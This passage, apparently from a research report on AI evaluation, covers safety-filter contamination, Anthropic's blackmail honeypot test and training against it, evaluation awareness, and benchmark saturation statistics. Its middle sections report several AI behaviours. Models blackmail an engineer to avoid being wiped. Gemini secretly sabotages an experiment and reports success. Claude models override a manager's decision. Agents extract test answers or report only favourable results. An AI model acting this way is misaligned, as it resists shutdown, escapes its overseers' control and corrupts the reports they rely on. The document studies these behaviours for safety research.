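
LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points almost disappears, because the filter caught few harmful prompts in either set, but Qwen3Guard's does not. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and classified just 66% of harmless ones correctly, although Young describes it as the filter that generalised best. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

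Qwen3Guard's drop is also far too large to be due to chance, since Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the 145 new prompts. More prompts of the same kind would narrow that margin but would not explain the drop, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in both style and age. Many public prompts bluntly ask for something harmful, while many of the new ones sound like ordinary professional questions. Young wrote the new prompts to test whether filters would miss them, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles likely to get past the filters.

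A filter could do badly on such prompts because they are harder to judge, even if it had memorised nothing. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. A student of computer security might ask the same question. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they may have shared an understanding of the prompts' purpose that a filter could not get from the text. Young accepts that the study cannot establish contamination and that a change of style or a real difference in ability could also explain the results.

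To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and match them as closely as Scale AI's new arithmetic problems matched GSM8K. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new prompts, the change in style would be the likely cause of its drop in performance.

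## Anthropic's blackmail test as a training target

Safety tests can become training targets too. In 2025, Anthropic published a test in which leading models often resorted to blackmail. It then trained two of its own models on scenarios much like the test, and in 2026 it described what the training had and had not fixed. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote the test, the training data and the main assessment of the results.

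### The blackmail scenario

In one version of Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation, a model handles email for a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the company's new leadership is about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can deal with the routine emails and accept the decision, or it can threaten to expose the affair.

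Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) reported that models from several companies chose blackmail in a test scenario, at rates of up to 96%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the 96% rate to Claude Opus 4. The researchers built the scenario to tempt the model, so the rate does not estimate how often it would blackmail a real person. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says the company had never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world.

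Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. All of these are honeypots, situations that offer a model some advantage for behaving badly.

Anthropic blames the blackmail on a gap in its safety training. It had trained Claude 4 models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary chats, but almost none of that training involved tools such as an email account. The company thinks the models therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in stories often do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

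Another possibility was that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. When Anthropic repeated its safety training on a small scale, the misbehaviour became slightly less common, so that part of the training was probably not the cause. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether training for other skills, such as programming, was responsible.

### Training on scenarios like the test

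Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, an extended version of Anthropic's post, describe attempts to fix the problem. In the main comparison they gave further training to Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the test and so could not have included descriptions of the scenarios. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot.

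The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots. In one, a model that inspects damaged fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers collected responses to such scenarios, kept about 10,000 in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Every example showed a model resisting a temptation much like those in the test, but the misalignment rate fell only to 15%.

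For the next attempt, the researchers generated responses by telling the model to be open about its uncertainty, work within established rules and oppose deception. They then deleted this instruction before training on the responses. The model still resisted the temptations, but now it explained why. In one scenario, it refused to alter performance data because that would be falsifying records, and planned to argue openly that the measure was unfair.

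Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the improvement did not come from extra examples. Almost tripling the amount of training text lowered the rate to about 1%.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues then tried data that looked quite different from the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. One user protects a power grid from computer attacks and wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains what the user should learn from an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human decisions.

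The 3-million-token dataset worked about as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting misalignment rate as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 | About 3 |
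| The same, larger set | About 85 | About 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | About 1 |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | About 3 | 19 |

The last row shows that changing the subject was not enough. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Without this step, training on the advice was hardly better than no extra training.

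The advice data was also partly dependent on the test. When the researchers asked a model to invent dilemmas, they told it they were worried about AI systems taking extreme action to advance their own interests. The dilemmas therefore addressed the fault behind the blackmail, though not the blackmail scenario.

### Which gains carried over

In a separate, broader automated assessment, an auditor model puts the model under test into many situations and scores what it does. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots, with either the 30-million-token or the 85-million-token set, did not reduce misaligned behaviour on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did best.

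The larger honeypot set and the advice set therefore led to almost the same score on the blackmail test and related tests. Only the advice set also improved the model's behavior elsewhere, which those scores alone could not have shown.

The researchers also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material was about the test, but the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment had a different starting point from the one in the table, so the 19% is not comparable with the 1%. In a related experiment, training on the constitution documents improved every measure on a lighter version of the automated assessment, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

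More varied training data also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed to ordinary harmful requests. Models trained on this mixture improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, perhaps because the training no longer tied safe behaviour only to plain chats.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and that other companies might get different results. They also do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

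### What a perfect score leaves open

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, never resorting to blackmail. Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had trained on the honeypots that resembled the evaluation.

Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from the expanded set and counted two deceptive actions. By the usual statistics, the true rate on such prompts is very probably below 0.02%. But the prompts were variants of a few core scenarios, so running more of them gives little evidence about other situations. In situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots.

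The later models' perfect scores are better evidence, but they have weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of the training data was among the most important parts of their work, and they compared those versions by their honeypot scores. This is tuning on the score, as described for LeaseTest. The later models' initial training data may also have included public discussions of the scenarios. The test is also saturated, since these models all get the same score.

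Anthropic withheld the full results on these scenarios from its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because the model often remarked that it was in a test. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind. *Teaching Claude why* nevertheless counts Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score.

### Models that recognise a test

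Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness may behave well in the test and worse in real use, even if nobody trained it to deceive.

Two outside organisations tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 at short notice, and Anthropic published their summaries in the system card. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. In tests by Apollo Research, a non-profit, 58% of the model's responses clearly referred to an evaluation, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

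When UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did no better than its predecessors. It was apparently no better at detecting tests, but the possibility of being in one came up more readily in its reasoning. Anthropic expects that the cause was additional safety training on behaviour similar to what the tests examined. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also attributed the change mostly to the model's alignment training.

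A model trained on thousands of artificial temptations could learn to behave well when a temptation is artificial, without learning to resist real ones. This would resemble the shortcut taken by prompt filters that learn where a prompt came from.

To find out how much recognition mattered, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". They found that several had grown stronger on the honeypots during training, suppressed these one at a time, and reran the scenarios.

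| Scenarios | Mentioned a test (%) | Misaligned, normal (%) | Misaligned, pattern suppressed (%) | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like the training data | Over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9 | About 11 |
| Research sabotage | 100 | 0 | Up to a few | Over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | Not given |

In one honeypot, the model has been leaking company techniques to students, and a scan is about to expose it. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence. With one pattern suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns never produced misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the deletion.

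Recognition seems to explain only part of the improvement. If it explained the whole improvement, suppressing it should have restored Sonnet 4's misalignment rates. Suppression nearly did so in the first kind of scenario, but only with the most effective patterns. For research sabotage, it restored a small part of the earlier rate. The estimate of recognition's share could be too high or too low, because suppression may leave some recognition intact or may impair the model's reasoning.

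The outside results also suggest a real improvement, but a smaller one than the near-zero score implies. In UK AISI's own scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo found no strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5, while other models had rates of up to 12% on some tasks, but it could not rule out that this was partly because Sonnet 4.5 recognized it was being tested.

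Other companies have the same problem. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes how training cut scheming by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini thirtyfold while the models became more aware of their situation. OpenAI accepts that models' ability to recognise alignment tests has already influenced the results. It cites its own o3 and work on Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, the organisation behind the fan-fiction experiment. If that is right, a falling misalignment rate may partly reflect how easily models recognise the test.

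Avoiding honeypots in training has not solved the problem. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its immediate predecessors. Anthropic also saw good results when it observed the model in internal use and in simulations that the company believed the model could not distinguish from real work.

### New scenarios in 2026

A new scenario can reveal problems that a familiar one no longer shows. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 models 20 times each on a fictional research project. In the scenario, the model under test has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, but its manager has overruled it and the experiment will start that night.

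Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of the 20 runs. In one, it replaced crucial data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. None of the Claude models tampered with it secretly, but some blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Opus 4.5 in eight and Opus 4.7 in two.

Open interference is much less serious than blackmail, and some people might sympathise with the model's objection. But the model was overriding a decision that belonged to its users, and a perfect score on the blackmail test had not indicated how often it would do so.

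The researchers found the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like adversarial data collection, such a search tends to produce a test that is hardest for the models it targets. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but, according to Lynch and colleagues, too few to rank the models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes misbehaved even when it suspected a test. It voiced suspicion in 12 of 20 runs and secretly tampered in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight. The difference is too small to mean much, but it does not suggest that suspicion made the model more careful.

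### Claude agents that optimise for alignment scores

Anthropic has also had Claude work on improving alignment scores. In an earlier study, Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In a later study, Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each, it read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on another model and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

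The researchers measured what share of the gap to a perfect score Claude closed. A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, closes three quarters of the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude, which made over 150 attempts in one run and saw the results, whereas the researchers could not revise their proposals. Choosing the best of so many attempts also risks adaptive overfitting, so it matters more that the best methods still worked on benchmarks Claude had never seen. They also worked on Petri, an automated auditing tool, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

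Anthropic then applied the approach to a more realistic case. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet undergone most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well need.

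An agent told to raise a score can also cheat. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could extract test answers from a remote server or report only favourable results. A monitoring model searched about 1,600 transcripts from the study and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Claude still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning. A model that hid its intentions better would make the monitoring and the scores less trustworthy.

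### Should developers train on safety tests?

There is a reasonable case for training directly on the test. If a developer finds that a model will blackmail people, it should try to fix this before release. It is also risky to leave dangerous situations out of the training data and hope that good behaviour in milder ones carries over. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly everything that needs fixing.

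Blackmail in a fictional company was a symptom of a broader fault. Training directly against the blackmail can remove this warning sign for the developer without fixing the fault. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky for this reason, and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour outside the test supports their view.

The advice experiment further weakens the case for direct training, because it achieved the same test score with about a twenty-eighth of the data and generalised better. Anthropic could therefore fix the blackmail while keeping the test out of its training data. If no such substitute worked on another developer's models, the developer might have to train on some kinds of honeypot and reserve entirely different ones for testing, preferably written by people outside the company. New variants of the same few scenarios would not be enough, since a model that recognises one is likely to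 recognise the rest.

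## How common saturation is across thousands of benchmarks

The benchmarks described so far may not be typical, since they are famous, often because models caught up with them so quickly. Surveys can show how often this happens to other benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covered only 60 language-model benchmarks but proposed a formula for how saturated each one is.

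### Progress curves up to 2022

Ott and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2022 from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. Their survey therefore describes AI research before ChatGPT appeared.

For each benchmark, they traced how the record score rose over time. They kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark with several metrics could have several curves. They then rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and used a clustering algorithm to group curves of similar shape.

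| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43 |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35 |
| Long stall, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22 |

The 35% of benchmarks whose curves flattened had not necessarily all saturated. After rescaling, a record that rose from 40% to 60% and stopped looks the same as one that rose from 75% to 95% and stopped. Ott and colleagues accept that a curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest. The count also leaves out any benchmark that an early model nearly solved, because such a benchmark would never have collected five records.

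Neglect was more common than any of these patterns. About 49% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. Among datasets with first results in 2018, roughly the top fifth appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Among 20 of the most used datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none among 20 of the least used. Leaderboards may attract researchers, but creators of promising datasets may also be more likely to build them.

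Some of the apparent neglect comes from gaps in the data. Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, found 14 that reported record scores, and estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all record results. With only 14 papers to go on, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing results make a benchmark look less used than it was, and can make a rising curve look flat.

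### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues chose most of their 60 benchmarks from the reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba publish with new models. They included a benchmark from these reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. The final list includes GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, GSM8K, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. If both models answer n questions, the standard error of the gap between them is

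SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n).

This is the standard error used for LeaseTest, extended to the difference between two independent scores. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is

S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if S is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

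However, they replaced n in the formula with an "effective" sample size of √n so that benchmark size, which ranges from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, would not dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. If the standard error is calculated with n = 500, it is √((0.09 + 0.1204)/500), or 2.05 percentage points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 4/2.05 = 1.95, and S is about 0.02, which counts as low saturation. If √500, or about 22, is used in place of 500, the standard error is 9.7 points, R is 0.41 and S is about 0.84, which counts as high saturation. R is below 1.96 in both cases, so the gap is not statistically significant at the 95% level.

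### Counting saturated benchmarks

With the full n, the index misses saturated benchmarks because R compares the best of five models with the worst. Even if all five were equally good and made independent mistakes, chance would separate the highest and lowest scores by about 1.6 standard errors on average. That gives an S of about 0.07, so the index would usually indicate low saturation for a test that cannot distinguish the models.

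Using √n instead of n multiplies the standard error by the fourth root of n. On a test of 500 questions, saturation then counts as high until the gap exceeds about 2.8 ordinary standard errors. This cut-off is sensible, because the best and worst of five equally good models would differ by more than 2.7 ordinary standard errors only one time in 20. But on a test of 10,000 questions, the gap has to exceed six ordinary standard errors, so the index would be high even for models that the test clearly separates.

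Akhtar and colleagues publish detailed figures for five benchmarks. The last two columns of the table recalculate them with the full n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with full n | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Under 0.001 | 2.9 |
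| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Under 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Under 0.001 | 8.7 |

The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, so it is saturated by any reasonable definition. Yet its saturation index, S, is only 0.14 when calculated with the full sample size n. LiveCodeBench has the opposite problem. It falls in the high-saturation group even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart.

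The paper is also inconsistent about Humanity's Last Exam. It says the exam separates models well, but with √n the gap is 1.23 standard errors, below the paper's own threshold of 1.96. The ordinary standard error shows that the exam does separate the models.

With the full n, the index S is always lower, so at most 29 benchmarks would count as highly saturated, and probably far fewer. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) would stay in the same category, although most of the others would move only to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

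Leaderboards often combine results from different set-ups, which adds uncertainty that more questions do not remove. This is a better argument for a larger standard error than the one in the paper, but there is no reason to expect the extra uncertainty to grow with the fourth root of n.

### High scores and close scores

The 29 benchmarks also include some that are stagnant rather than saturated. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, but its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring scores near the ceiling, but they estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so every benchmark meets that condition automatically.

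Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler definition. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. By August 2025, 27 of the 52 were saturated. This definition would exclude LiveBench, at about 79%. It would include a test on which the top five models ranged from 81% to 95%, even though the test still separated them well.

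Of the 25 benchmarks below 80%, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. By Deveci and Ataman's figures, models had surpassed at most 27 of the 37 benchmarks released before 2025, or 73%, though they conclude that models had surpassed nearly all of them. They also found that companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it. Surveys based on company reports can therefore miss saturated benchmarks that every company has dropped.

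Some tasks may have a ceiling well below 100%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated.

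Majumdar attributes this to differences in how much the prompt determines the answer. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, but two readers can disagree about which story is better, and no model can satisfy both. If this explanation is right, scores on the writing benchmarks may already be as high as they can get. The scores could also have levelled off because models share a weakness in writing or because the graders are unreliable, and the index provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

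### Age and test size

If developers gradually adapt their models to a test, older benchmarks should be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study divided 60 benchmarks into three age groups, an average of 20 per group. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference they found.

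Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless describe age as a strong predictor of saturation, because it had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that also included test size, curation, language and other properties. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in S, but a model with that many inputs can fit 60 data points closely without predicting new ones well. The survey also compares different benchmarks at one moment, so it does not show how any of them changes with age.

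The figure for young benchmarks may matter more. If the top models already have close scores on over 40% of benchmarks less than two years old, many benchmarks stop being able to rank those models soon after release, as GLUE did.

Larger tests had lower saturation, but part of this relationship comes from the formula. In the example with scores of 90% and 86%, increasing the test from 500 to 8,000 questions lowers S from 0.84 to 0.51 with the same scores. The result is useful because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but it is not evidence that developers find large tests harder to optimise for.

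More-cited benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, and the association was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger.

### Private tests and expert questions

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that private test sets did not saturate more slowly than public ones. Its conference abstract reports that hiding test data "shows no protective effect", but the sample had only four private benchmarks.

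If keeping a test private halved the chance of high saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private tests would still be highly saturated about 26% of the time. The survey could easily have missed a large benefit. A more reasonable conclusion is that private tests can still saturate quickly, as FrontierMath's fourth tier had already shown.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowd workers, but the crowdsourced ones were also significantly older. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages too. However, splitting 60 benchmarks by both age and authorship leaves few in each group, and the researchers warn that age may explain part of the difference.

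The survey cites ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert benchmarks that remained unsaturated after years of use. ARC-AGI is no longer a good example, because by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored over 90% on both versions the survey covers. Calculating S would also require the fifth-best scores, but version 1 has almost no room left for improvement. Its scores over time resemble the curves Ott and colleagues found, in which a long stall ends in a sudden rise.

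Akhtar and colleagues also recommend benchmarks that keep changing, and cite Dynabench as an example to follow. Dynabench is not among the 60 benchmarks, so their statistics do not test this advice. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which do add new questions, are both in the highly saturated group. New questions can separate models of nearly equal ability only if the questions are also harder or there are more of them.

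### Larger tests and reported uncertainty

Akhtar and colleagues want leaderboards to publish confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the top models. They also recommend larger tests, harder questions and separate scores for different skills.

A test needs more questions to detect a smaller gap in accuracy between two models. If the models' mistakes are independent, it needs about 1,030 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true accuracies of 90% and 86%, and about 14,800 to have the same chance with 90% and 89%.

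Comparing the models question by question can reduce these numbers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes treating leaderboards this way, since all the models answer the same questions. Suppose in the 500-question example the better model alone answers 30 questions correctly and the weaker model alone answers 10. The gap is still 4 points, but its standard error falls from 2.05 points to √(40 − 20²/500)/500, or 1.25 points. At 3.2 standard errors, the gap is clearly significant for that pair, and about 385 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. To allow this comparison, leaderboards would have to publish each model's result on every question, not just total scores.

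Safety tests need many more questions because the failures they look for are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of safety prompts and asked how likely each was to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The probabilities ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. For an 80% chance, each model would need about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679 prompts.

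Here 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detection. HarmBench, a widely used set, has 400 prompts. A small set can still put an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.75%, but the test could not show whether another model is twice as safe.

### Rules for retiring a benchmark

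Companies have little reason to abandon a test on which their models do well. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, therefore propose a formal process for retirement. They list seven grounds:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced data that let a model score well by favouring the most common answer
- a high rate of wrong labels
- a task that no longer matters
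- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in what words or labels mean

A reviewer would first assess the benchmark against these criteria. A public report would then give the reasons for the decision, any replacement and guidance on interpreting old scores. Finally, the organisers would mark the benchmark as retired wherever people find it and notify its main users. If the creators have abandoned the benchmark, a government body or industry group could do all this, with an appeals process. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their documentation.

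Organisers can also retire part of a benchmark. One study found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it examined, but estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors. The organisers could withdraw the virology section and keep the rest, as long as they gave the new version its own number so that nobody compared its scores with the old ones.

OpenAI followed parts of this process when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, but it was judging a test it competed on. An independent review board might have checked the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, before recommending it.

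San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark creators to decide in advance what will trigger revision or retirement. Their index, S, is an obvious candidate for the trigger, but a rule that retired benchmarks with an S of 0.7 or more would remove LiveCodeBench if S were calculated with √n and keep it if S were calculated with the full n.

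A rule that retires benchmarks only because their top scores are close would also discard stagnant benchmarks that might become useful again. In Ott and colleagues' data, 22% of the curves rose sharply after a long stall. It would be safer to retire a benchmark for saturation only when the top scores are both too close to separate and near the highest score a correct system could get.
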